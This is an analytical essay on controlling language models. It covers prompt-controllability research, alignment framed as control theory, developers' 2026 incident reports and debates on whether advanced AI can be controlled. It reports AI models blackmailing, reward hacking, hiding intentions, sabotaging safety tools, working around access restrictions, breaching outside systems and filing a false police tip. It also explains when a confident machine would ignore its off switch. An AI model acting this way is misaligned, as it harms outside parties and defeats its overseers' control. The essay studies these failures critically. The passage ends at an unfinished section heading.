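A large language model is a program that continues text. At each step, it uses billions of numbers called weights to calculate a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting existing text, much of it from the internet. They then adjust the weights further so that the model's answers earn higher scores from people or automatic tests.

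Training a model is a form of design, since the weights are fixed by the time a user steers it. But it is less precise than designing a bowl to hold a ball, where anyone can predict from the bowl's shape where the ball will settle. Data and rewards push a model's behaviour in some direction without specifying it, so developers have to test the model to learn how it behaves.

A version of Anthropic's model Claude threatened blackmail in some tests. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says newer models no longer make such threats. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports substantial progress on the blackmail tests but describes other failures, such as agents that alter records or hide a change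 to a program.

Training with rewards can also have side effects. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic study of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. An experimental model trained on real coding tasks later hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do either.

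Users steer the finished model with prompts, the text they give it to continue or answer. The same text can serve as design or as control. If a developer trains a model on five polite letters, the weights change for everyone, whereas pasting those letters into a prompt affects only that conversation. Many companies also start every conversation with standing instructions, which the company can quickly rewrite but the user can't change.

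### Prompts as a control input

Researchers began applying control theory to prompts in 2023, treating a model with fixed weights as the system to be controlled. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) took the most recent stretch of text as the state and the user's tokens as the input. Because a model normally picks each token partly at random, it can produce almost any sentence from almost any start, though usually with negligible probability. The paper therefore called a model controllable only if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes the model almost certain to produce it. It counted a sentence as meaningful if someone could assemble it from fragments of text on the internet.

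Soatto and colleagues proved that a user can control the end of the text if, with every other token held fixed, each choice of one particular token leads to a different next token. Real models surely break this condition, since changing one word of a question often leaves the first word of the answer the same. They therefore postulated a similar one-to-one relation between meanings instead of words. They called this postulate the most fragile part of their analysis and said testing it was beyond the experiments of the time.

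Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, tested whether they could make a chosen token a language model's most likely next one by putting up to 10 tokens in front of 8 to 32 tokens of Wikipedia text. A search program chose the added tokens, and these often made no sense to a human reader. The models were Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b.

The search for prompts that produce a target continuation succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time when the target was the word that came next in the article, and at least 85 per cent of the time when it was one of the model's own 75 most likely continuations. With targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, it succeeded for Falcon-7b in 46 per cent of cases. In some of these, a prompt of four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely continuations into the most likely. All three figures are minimums for how often the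 target can be reached, because the search may have missed prompts that would have worked.

If a language model always picks the most likely next token, each prompt leads to a single output, so short prompts cannot produce every longer text. Falcon has a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens. From a given start, prompts of up to 10 tokens can make it produce at most about one in 65,000 of all possible 11-token texts. This limit holds no matter who writes the prompts, but it hardly matters to users because nearly all of those texts are gibberish.

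Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a prompt can steer the output of an attention layer, the part of the model that combines information from different tokens. The layer's output is a weighted average of contributions from the tokens in the user's prompt and from the text already there. Each prompt token can contribute only a limited amount, so a short prompt can't correct the output if the existing text moves it too far from the target. The largest deviation a prompt can correct grows in proportion to the prompt's length. The limit may be too loose to rule out much in practice, because it also grows exponentially with the size of the numbers that represent the tokens. Bhargava and colleagues left open whether the result extends to a whole model, which has many such layers with other operations between them.

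*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) notes that the proof in *Taming AI Bots* needs strong assumptions. It also describes an attempt to treat a series of prompts as open-loop control, without a guarantee that the conversation would settle where the user wanted. Much of the newer work uses inputs other than prompts. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, survey methods that edit the model's weights or alter its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while running. These methods give the controller more ways to influence the model than the prompt alone.

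### How GenCtrl estimates what a model can do

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Apple, avoids most assumptions about the model by sampling its outputs. It treats a dialogue as a control process. After an opening text, the user makes a request, the model replies, and a program scores the reply, for example on how formal it is from 0 to 1. The user can then respond with a correction, and the process repeats for several turns.

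The reachable set contains every score that some series of requests can produce from a given opening. The controllable set contains the scores that are reachable from every opening. Because a model can produce only a countable number of texts, an exact score such as one third may be unreachable, so Cheng and colleagues divide the scale into *N* bins and ask which bins the model can reach. They also ignore any bin that random requests reach with a probability below *p*.

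To estimate the reachable set, they draw requests at random and record the results. A bin with a probability of at least *p* escapes *m* independent samples with a probability of at most (1 − *p*) to the power *m*. The chance that any of the *N* bins escapes is at most *N* times that. To keep this chance below *δ*, it is enough to take

*m* ≥ ln(*δ*/*N*) / ln(1 − *p*)

samples, and at least *N*. With 10 bins and both *p* and *δ* at 0.05, that is 104 samples. When Cheng and colleagues checked the formula on one model by repeating the whole procedure 200 times at different sample sizes, about 40 samples turned out to be enough. (An example in their appendix, with *p* at 0.001 and eight bins, asks for 2,204 samples, but the formula requires 5,073.)

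Estimating the controllable set also requires sampling openings. Cheng and colleagues relax the definition so that a bin counts as controllable if it can be reached from at least 90 per cent of openings. They estimate the reachable set for each sampled opening and keep only the bins that appear in every set. With their settings and 10 bins, the formulas require roughly 60 openings and 200 dialogues from each, or about 12,000 dialogues.

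The guarantee for this second step is only that the method is unlikely to accept many bins that too few openings can reach. According to a footnote, the method never misses a controllable bin, but that is true only of bins that every opening can reach. A bin that 95 per cent of openings can reach is controllable by the 90 per cent definition, yet it would appear in all 60 estimates only about 5 per cent of the time. GenCtrl's positive results are therefore stronger than its negative ones.

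GenCtrl works for any model, but each guarantee covers only the kinds of request, openings and scoring program used in the experiment. Unlike Bode's integral, which covers every linear controller, a negative result from GenCtrl does not rule out that a differently worded request would succeed.

### What the GenCtrl experiments found

The main experiments used three small language models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, with three to four billion weights each. Mistral-7B wrote the openings. In the formality task, the user asked for a story with a given level of formality. After each reply, the user said whether it was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores.

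When the request included no examples, none of the three models could reach the whole range within five turns. The table gives the share of each range that was controllable when the first request included five examples.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story with a given formality | Not all | All | All |
| Even or odd number | Not all | All | Not all |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | Below 80% | Below 80% | 80% |
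| Sentence with a given average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |

The rankings change from task to task. Qwen3-4B did best with even and odd numbers but worst with word length, where it often produced stock sentences such as one about a quick brown fox. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number, but not reliably enough from every opening to count as controllable.

Feedback helped less than one might expect. In one dialogue, Qwen3-4B was asked for a formality of 25.65 per cent. Its first attempt scored 12.27 and its second 25.24. But when asked for 96.31 per cent, it scored 99.72, 99.64, 99.62 and 99.64, and its fourth reply was identical to its second. Across many dialogues, the replies tended to overshoot the target instead of settling on it. Five examples in the first request helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B more than five turns of feedback did, while the feedback helped SmolLM3-3B more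 than the examples did.

In tests of Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the controllable share of the formality range grew with model size. But even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average when given no examples, while random answers would miss by a third.

Cheng and colleagues also tested image generators. They requested between 0 and 20 objects from each of 80 categories, and the best generator, FLUX-s, typically missed by 3.5 objects. Generators also tended to put objects in the middle of the picture, regardless of the position requested. FLUX-s and another generator, SDXL, produced the full range of colour saturations, but with almost no relation to the values requested (the correlation was below 0.1).

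The saturation result shows that a full controllable set isn't enough for control in the ordinary sense. A generator that produced random saturations regardless of its instructions would also cover the range. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure separately how closely the output follows the request.

They conclude that controllability is fragile, because it depends on the model, the task and the prompt, and success at one task doesn't predict success at another. That seems right for the models they tested, but it is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, which are far larger and can often run programs, so they could count the letters in a sentence before sending it. The method also needs many more samples to cover the outcomes that matter most to safety. If there are only two bins, safe and unsafe, and one request in a million leads to an unsafe reply, the formula requires about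 3.7 million samples for a 95 per cent chance of covering both bins from a single opening. Someone deliberately searching for the bad request may find it much sooner.

### Forcing an output and ensuring a good one

A model is fully controllable if each possible output has a prompt that produces it, and safe if no prompt produces a harmful output. If any possible output is harmful, a model cannot have both properties when the same person chooses the prompts. Soatto and colleagues recognised this and warned that a skilled adversary can steer a controllable chatbot to any output.

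Developers can reduce the conflict by giving different people different powers. A user doesn't need access to every output, just as a Rafale pilot doesn't need every stick movement to be passed on in full to the control surfaces. But the developer has to decide which outputs to block. A filter that blocks all cruel language, for instance, would also stop a novelist from writing a villain's speech.

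Soatto and colleagues proposed that a chatbot should estimate where a conversation is heading and intervene before it becomes toxic, because a filter on finished replies may act too late. They modelled this as a contest between an adversary, who tries to reach a toxic state in as few turns as possible, and a designer, who tries to make that take longer while interfering as little as possible with ordinary users. They didn't expect the problem to be solvable for real chatbots without much simpler assumptions. They also argued that a chatbot should see plenty of toxic text in training, because it has to recognise such text to avoid it.

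Controlling one property can also disturb others. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested how well models followed requests to change properties of a text, such as reading difficulty and formality. It measured errors in the requested changes separately from unrequested changes. The median error in the requested change fell from 0.667 with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 with the 70-billion-weight version, but the total error hardly improved because the unrequested changes remained. This is consistent with GenCtrl's finding that larger models are more controllable, since GenCtrl measured one property at a time and wouldn't have detected side effects on other properties.

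Direct changes to a model's activations need the same check. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes a standard set of tests that compare the steered model with the original on language quality, general ability, and safety and reliability. A method that reliably makes a model polite would fail these tests if it also made the model worse at arithmetic.

### Formal control theory for alignment

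AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. He objects that most of this research reports how particular models behaved in particular tests, without the kind of general guarantees that engineers expect in other fields. He also thinks researchers seldom examine how their methods interact.

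To organise the work, he divides an AI system into ten layers, from the physical hardware at the bottom, through training and outputs, to groups of AI systems and society at the top. Each layer would have its own measurements and controls. A fault at one layer may need a correction at another. For example, developers might change the training data after a system harms the public.

Perrier illustrates the idea with a small two-layer model. During training, the weights change by a correction the developer chooses, plus noise. A safety score is a fixed weighted sum of the weights, plus more noise. He controls this system with LQG, the optimal method that Doyle showed has no guaranteed safety margin.

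Another problem is that the example estimates all the weights from a single score, though every measurement of that score reveals the same weighted sum. If there are two or more weights, each with its own noise, the controller's uncertainty about whatever that sum doesn't reveal grows without limit, so the steady estimator that Perrier uses doesn't exist. In reality, developers can read every weight exactly from a file, but they don't know how the weights determine behaviour, although the example assumes that they do.

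Perrier calls it a toy, and he also answers several more general objections. One is that AI models are too complex for control theory. He replies that engineers have methods for uncertain and partly unknown systems, and that even rough models can give useful bounds. This is true, but a bound is only as reliable as the stated limits on the uncertainty. His own list of future research starts with models of AI agents that are both accurate and simple enough to use.

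In a single conversation with a fixed model, the text so far fully describes the system's state, but there are far too many possible texts to check individually. A thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10^4,000 different texts. Engineers can control a room's heating because a few temperatures summarise the movements of countless molecules, but nobody has found a similarly short summary of a language model. An agent's state also includes any files and websites it can change.

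Control theory also requires measurable outputs, and few of the important ones have a reliable sensor. In 2023 Soatto and colleagues tested the best public programs for predicting which of two answers people would prefer. On six datasets, the programs agreed with people 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 57 per cent for always giving the same answer. Some sensors may be getting worse. Fortune (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own evaluations, the written reasoning of its Astra model revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

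Finally, the system has to be stable or be made stable. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes an arrangement that can be stable, in which an ordinary controller acts every few milliseconds and a language model changes that controller's settings every few seconds or minutes. If the ordinary loop tolerates disturbances and the language model's errors stay within a known bound, the whole system stays near its target. How far it may stray grows with the size of the errors and the time between the model's decisions.

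A designer can impose such a bound on a language model's answer when the answer is a single number, such as the target temperature for a house, but nobody can generally prove one for the model's answers. An agent that writes software or sends messages doesn't produce a single number that a designer could limit in this way.

Developers also replace their models every few months. A control engineer who had measured one model's responses would have to start again with the next, and might well learn too slowly to keep up, as Xie and Guo's controller did.

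### What the companies reported in 2026

During 2026 the leading developers published many accounts of their own models misbehaving. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later added a fourth case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

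In the fourth case, the task became impossible partway through. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model tried eight times to leave the task, but the test environment gave it no way to do so. The model then looked for other ways to finish, and almost never considered in its reasoning that the system it attacked might belong to an outsider.

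Anthropic's October report covered less serious incidents on real websites, some run by US government agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

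In one of these cases, a model working on practice tasks sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information, but nobody had thought to rule out submitting forms. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. After a delay that long, feedback can improve later models or tests, but it can't correct the action itself.

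OpenAI drew similar lessons from its most prominent incident, in which its agents breached part of the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure. Its technical report on the incident describes reward hacking as a common problem in training, and persistence as a valuable trait that can make misalignment worse. Rewarding a model for completing hard tasks also rewards it for getting past obstacles, some of which people have put there on purpose.

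Outside researchers exposed another OpenAI case. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how they documented activity by the company's agents on a German-language coding forum, where the agents reportedly made over 15,000 edits. OpenAI responded that no clear standard yet exists for reporting such cases, and Fortune reports that the company is developing a framework. The evaluator METR lists incidents from several companies in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and warns that it can't rule out much more severe ones that companies didn't report or notice. Nobody can therefore calculate from public reports how often agents misbehave, or compare one company's safety with another's.

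OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and held back certain larger training runs until it had set stricter requirements for them. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, as OpenAI explains in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra.

Pausing a training run is a simple form of control that works regardless of what the model has learned. But OpenAI set the new requirements itself and paused only after its agents had breached another company's systems. It restarted one of the large runs on 28 August.

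### Why the incidents prove no limit in principle

The record is strong evidence about how developers control AI agents today. Two of the leading developers had good reason to avoid embarrassment, yet they repeatedly failed to foresee what their agents would do and sometimes took weeks to notice. A more capable agent with the same persistence and the same gaps in its controls could do much more harm.

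These incidents had causes that people can change, whereas a limit in principle would have to hold for every model and every way of running one. Someone had connected a test to the internet by mistake, a model had no working way to give up, and a list of forbidden actions left one out. None of these causes involved undecidability. For example, checking whether a test computer can reach the internet doesn't require predicting what a model will do.

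Anthropic says that many of the behaviours in its four cybersecurity incidents changed considerably as its training evolved between model generations. This is the company's own judgement, and the changes may not all be improvements, but it suggests that these behaviours aren't a fixed property of learned models.

The results of the companies' remedies will provide better evidence about the limits of control than the incidents did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. If such incidents stop, the old arrangement was at fault. If they continue, they will be harder to blame on simple mistakes, though that still won't show that every arrangement must fail.

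## The argument that advanced AI cannot be controlled

People could fix the causes of the 2026 incidents, but several writers argue that no such fix would be enough to control a sufficiently advanced AI. Some of their arguments rest on the AI's speed or intelligence, and one rests on the number of effects it would have on the world.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave an early version, which runs roughly as follows:

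- A machine can finish a task before people understand how it is doing it.
- People correct machines by feedback, so they have to learn that something is wrong while there is still time to act.
- They may therefore find out too late that they should have switched a machine off, even if the switch works.

Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which patients have working muscles but can't stand up because they can't feel what position their muscles are in. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt after learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

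Wiener accepted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but it might take generations. He advised making sure, before starting a machine that nobody can interrupt, that its purpose is one people really want. This has to be done when the machine is designed, because control after it starts will come too late.

A machine's speed matters less here than Wiener suggested. How dangerous a delay is depends on how fast the harm grows during it, which is why the bounds for unstable machines contain the product *pτ*. A pocket calculator is far faster than its user, but nothing gets worse while the user reads the answer. The bottle factory is slow, and its owner fails by not looking at the stock, though a counter could stop the line when the warehouse is full. Wiener's conclusion holds only where harm grows faster than any available monitor, human or automatic, can respond.

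Wiener had another argument that does not depend on speed. People want a machine, like a slave, to be both intelligent and obedient, and he thought it could not be completely both. He pointed to the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters. But a Greek slave had wishes that did not come from his master, and it is not obvious that a machine would.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a draughts program that learned to beat him, denied Wiener's claim in a reply published that September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine has no will and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. The exchange reached the newspapers, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a headline about IBM experts offering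 reassurance about "electronic brains". In draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", but accepted that computers had come much closer to the brain.

In the same comments, Samuel endorsed Wiener's earlier remark that the danger in machines is people's own stupidity in material form. That concedes most of Wiener's argument, because neither the bottle factory nor the Chernobyl reactor had a will. Samuel's point about rules also applies poorly to learned models, because nobody writes the rules they follow. His reply works better against the stronger claim that a very intelligent machine must want to escape control. Intelligence alone doesn't make a machine want anything, so anyone who predicts resistance has to explain where it would come from.

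The economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) offers one explanation. People lose their resources to an AI if three conditions hold:

- The AI's interests differ from theirs.
- It would do best with more resources than they and all weaker agents hold.
- It has more power than they do.

An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could meet all three conditions, because more resources would let it make more paperclips. If any of the conditions fails, control cannot be lost in this way.

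### Yampolskiy's case from many theorems

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the most sweeping version of the argument. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and reasons as follows:

- Controlling it would require people to solve several smaller problems, such as verifying its program, predicting its behaviour and agreeing on what it should value.
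- Researchers have proved that many of these problems have no complete solution.
- When human extinction is possible, partial safety is not enough.
- So people cannot safely control a superintelligence.

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops as soon as the passenger tells it to, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to a gym for the exercise. He sets out to prove that none of these can guarantee both safety and control.

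He argues against explicit control by imagining that the machine is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also disobeyed. This shows that some sentences are useless as orders, but the car will still stop when the passenger next tells it to. In the engineering sense of control, "Disobey!" doesn't specify a state for the car to be in, so failing to carry it out is not a loss of control.

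His case against delegated control is better. A machine that does what people would want if they were wiser might serve an imagined future humanity whose values conflict with those of people alive now. He gives no separate proof for the two kinds in between, describing them only as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. Yet most people would choose these kinds, and the loss of control can be very small, as when a passenger's car takes a few seconds longer to reach the hard shoulder.

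The theorems that Yampolskiy cites are genuine, but most of them don't prove as much as he claims. He concludes from Conant and Ashby's theorem and Ashby's law that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model it. But Conant and Ashby define a model so broadly that a closed stopcock counts as a model of the water main. A controller only has to distinguish the situations that call for different responses.

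Yampolskiy considers the reply to the argument from Rice's theorem that designers can choose a program they are able to check. He accepts this in theory, but expects the first human-level AI to come from people who paid no attention to safety. Of about 10,000 people at a leading machine learning conference, perhaps 100 attend a safety workshop. Even if each of those 100 is ten times as productive as each of the others, they do only about 9 per cent of the total work (1,000 units out of 10,900). This gives a 9 per cent chance that the AI will be designed for safety from the start, and a 91 per cent chance that it will be what Yampolskiy calls an arbitrary one.

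Attendance is a poor guide to this, because one safety team's methods can affect everything a company releases. The argument also changes the meaning of "arbitrary", since Rice's theorem is about all programs at once, while a carelessly designed AI is one particular program. People may be unable to check that program because it is huge and nobody understands it, but this is a practical difficulty that better tools might reduce.

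Other results concern what people should want from a machine. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can turn individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. A similar theorem covers three measures of whether predictions are fair to different groups. Suppose a program predicts who will fail to repay a loan, and in each of two groups it flags 80 per cent of those who will fail and 20 per cent of those who won't. If half of the first group will fail, 80 per cent of the flags in that group are correct. If a fifth of the second group will fail, only 50 per cent of the flags in that group are correct. Unless the groups have the same failure rate or the program is perfect, these three percentages can't all be equal across the groups.

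So no AI can satisfy every reasonable idea of fairness. Neither can a court or a parliament, but people can still reverse a ruling or vote a government out. These theorems restrict the objectives anyone could give a machine, but they have little bearing on whether people could stop or correct it.

### From incomplete control to inadequate control

If the theorems rule out only complete control, the argument depends on the premise that anything less is inadequate. Yampolskiy's standard of complete certainty doesn't distinguish superintelligence from other machines. He calls a noughts-and-crosses program fully controllable and safe, but he also quotes the engineering maxim that anything that can fail will fail, which applies to the computer running that program too. The important difference is how much harm a failure could do.

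A constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. But if the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every decade, the total over all future time is only about 2 per cent. Anyone who claims that partial safety isn't enough must therefore show that the risk starts high or fails to fall. Yampolskiy argues that a more capable machine is more autonomous, and so less controllable. This may well be usually true, but he doesn't measure capability or autonomy, and a designer can make a machine more capable without giving it more freedom to act.

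Yampolskiy also argues that whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent, so control would require an endless series of increasingly intelligent controllers. Kan and colleagues' experiment provides a narrow counterexample, in which a small, fixed proof checker could constrain a far more capable AI agent because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Nobody has a comparable test for a business plan or a new drug, so the difficulty he describes is serious wherever people can't easily judge results.

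The claim that nothing can control a more intelligent agent also complicates his own worst case. He quotes the observation that an AI would face its own control problem if it switched on a more powerful AI. A machine that accepted his conclusion would have a reason not to build a successor. If it could reliably pass its goals on to a more intelligent machine, a method of doing so exists, although people might not be able to find it.

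Yampolskiy argues that malicious users present another dilemma, because an AI that obeys them is dangerous, and if it refuses, everyone else loses control as well. But a machine can obey different people for different purposes, as a bank's vault does. He also quotes a proof that safe AI would not be enough, because somebody could copy it, strip out the protections and distribute the result. That is a real danger, but it comes from what people do with the technology, as it would if someone took the brakes off a car.

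Yampolskiy points out that nobody has shown the problem to be solvable, and argues that those who think it is should prove it. He quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who replies that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is impossible. Without a proof on either side, the question stays open. It is reasonable to ask a company, before it builds a machine, to show that the machine won't kill everyone. If the company fails to show this, that would be a reason not to build the machine, but it wouldn't prove that nobody could ever control it.

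### An AI that maintains itself

The philosopher Forrest Landry developed a different argument, which Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research, has set out in online posts. It covers even an AI that wants to protect people:

- An AI that no longer needed people would have to make, repair and replace its own parts.
- Every part has side effects on other parts and on the world. Tracking them takes more parts, which have side effects of their own, so the AI can never track and correct all of them.
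- Some of the uncorrected effects help the parts that cause them to last or multiply, and those parts become more common.
- Machines can thrive at temperatures and pressures that would kill people, so the world gradually becomes unfit for people, whatever the AI was meant to do.

Landry and Ellen are almost certainly right that no machine can track all its own effects. The number of possible groups of parts doubles with each part added, so a thousand parts form more groups than any computer could list. But a controller doesn't need to track everything. A thermostat doesn't detect the draughts, kettles and people that affect a room, because it measures only their combined result. The lethal conditions at the end of the argument, such as extreme heat, are large-scale and easy to measure, and an AI could correct them without knowing which of its parts was responsible. Under the data-rate theorem,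 the data rate a controller needs likewise depends on how fast deviations grow, regardless of how many interactions cause them.

Ellen answers that detection takes time, and that in a chaotic world a tiny effect can grow large before anyone corrects it. It can also be hard to say in advance what would count as an error. For example, industry spent decades releasing chemicals used in refrigerators before chemists realised that the chemicals destroy ozone, and governments then phased most of them out. People could correct this dangerous side effect without tracking every molecule, though they were fortunate that it grew slowly.

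The premise about selection is less secure. Parts with harmful effects spread only if new parts inherit whatever causes those effects, and a digital machine can check its copies for errors. If it keeps three copies of each bit, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, a majority vote goes wrong about three times in a trillion. Ellen correctly objects that this protects stored data but doesn't prevent harm from parts that work as designed, or from changes the AI makes as it learns. In those cases, however, what spreads depends largely on what the AI decides to build, and some readers replied that an AI that cared about people would notice the problem and build something else.

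Ellen thinks this assumes that the AI's decisions can govern everything its parts do, which is the point in dispute. The argument is more convincing for many competing AIs than for one that faces no rivals. An AI that uses no resources to keep people safe could outgrow those that do, just as a careless firm can undercut a careful one.

### Aguirre's slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that superintelligent AI would take power away from whoever built it. He writes that meaningful human control requires people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency.

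Aguirre thinks people would fail to meet these conditions for three reasons. They would be in a contest for control with an AI that is faster and better at strategy. Even if the AI had the right goals, people couldn't follow what it was doing well enough to have meaningful control. Competition also pushes companies and governments to delegate more to AI than they safely can.

He illustrates the problem of speed with a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the company's rate. A one-hour meeting lasts 50 company hours, and a night's sleep lasts 400, or ten working weeks. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, retells the story with well-meaning staff who can't wait for decisions and gradually find ways to work around their boss.

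The story is persuasive about an executive who has no help, but many overseers are absent most of the time. A board that meets for eight days a year, about one working day in thirty, relies on auditors, accounts and rules about what managers may sign. These checks sometimes fail badly, but the board is far from powerless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that control doesn't require a person to approve every action. Limited permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed responses can reduce the burden, provided people can still restrain the system when conditions change.

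Helping the executive shifts part of the problem to the auditors. Auditors fast enough for this company would also have to be AIs, and if they had the same training as the staff, they might share the same faults. However, they could be much more limited than the staff, with permission only to read records and raise an alarm.

Aguirre's conditions are also stricter than control always requires. The pilot of an X-29 couldn't shut down the flight computer without losing the aircraft, but still controlled the aircraft. Such dependence can still be dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way of providing essential services afterwards. Being able to shut the system down gives such an organisation little control unless it has another way to provide those services.

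Aguirre's conclusion is narrower than Yampolskiy's. He accepts that people might in theory reach a controlled superintelligence through formally verified systems, built with extreme care and extended gradually, but says this would require almost completely reversing current priorities. His argument is therefore mainly about how AI is being developed now, and depends more on what companies and governments do than on any theorem.

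Aguirre's remedy is also a matter of design. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) explains that today's systems may be capable, general or autonomous, but don't combine all three at the level of the best people. That combination would let machines replace people altogether, and Aguirre wants developers to stop short of it.

### Whether AI is easy to control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, argued the opposite in *AI is easy to control* (2023). Developers can read and change every number in a model and run it as often as they like. Training adjusts those numbers directly towards the behaviour the developers want. Parents and employers have no such access to a human brain, yet most people turn out reasonably well behaved. Belrose and Pope add that it should still be easy to give human values to an AI that thinks too fast for people to supervise.

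This is a good answer to part of Aguirre's case. Unlike an ordinary opponent, an AI has a mind that people can rewrite, at least while they hold the only copies of it.

*Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* raises several objections:

- Success in controlling systems weaker than people may not carry over to stronger ones.
- Training shapes behaviour without necessarily making human values the system's goal.
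- A system can learn what people value without adopting those values.
- Current language models can't evaluate a superintelligence's plans.

The third objection is right, since a good swindler also knows what the victim wants. The post also criticizes Belrose and Pope for discussing only loss of control and neglecting misaligned goals. This seems unfair, because instilling values is half of their argument.

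Experience since then supports something between the two positions. Anthropic reports that its newer models have stopped making blackmail threats, but training on coding tasks also led an experimental model to hide its intentions. Being able to change every weight is much less useful when nobody knows which change will have the intended effect. The claim that AI can be controlled would be easier to defend than the claim that it is easy to control.

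### Machines unsure of their objective

Russell's proposed machines, which are unsure what people want, have an incentive to leave their off switch alone. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* discusses a 2017 model in which the machine has this incentive because the person may have information it lacks.

Suppose a machine has a plan that is worth either +10 or −10 to its owner, and it estimates a 60 per cent chance that the plan is good. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 2. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner always knows which plans are good, the owner will stop the plan if it is bad, so the expected value is 6. A machine whose goal is to serve the owner's interests therefore does better by letting the owner switch it off.

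Real owners make mistakes. Let *q* be the machine's estimate of the chance that the plan is good, and let *e* be the owner's chance of judging wrongly, whether the plan is good or bad. Going ahead is worth 10(2*q* − 1), and letting the owner decide is worth 10(*q* − *e*). The machine does better by deferring only if

*e* < 1 − *q*,

which means that the owner must be wrong less often than the machine expects to be. With *q* at 60 per cent, the owner can err up to 40 per cent of the time. With *q* at 99 per cent, the owner can err less than 1 per cent of the time before the machine prefers to ignore the switch.

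A very capable machine might therefore stop deferring. If its confidence is justified, its owner is better off for that. The danger is that the machine is confident but wrong, for instance because it never considered the possibility that matches what its owner really wants. If it puts *q* at 99 per cent when the true figure is 50, going ahead is worth nothing on average, while deferring to an owner who errs 5 per cent of the time would be worth 4.5. Russell observes that the machine will never be completely certain what people want, but the formula implies that a little uncertainty is not enough to make it defer. It must also consider itself more likely to be wrong than its owner is.

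The owner's error rate also depends on what information the machine shares. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggests studying whether a strategic machine has an incentive to share the information a person needs to use the switch well. Producing that information may make the machine perform worse.

Yampolskiy objects that a machine isn't safely controlled if it doesn't know how it should do its job. That standard is too strict, because it implies that a passenger has no control over a taxi if the driver has to ask for the address. The difficulties Russell lists are more serious. People are inconsistent and often act against their own interests, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. For example, a chess player's losing moves don't show that the player wanted to lose. Different people's wishes also conflict, and some people enjoy the suffering of others.

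### Machines built to accept correction

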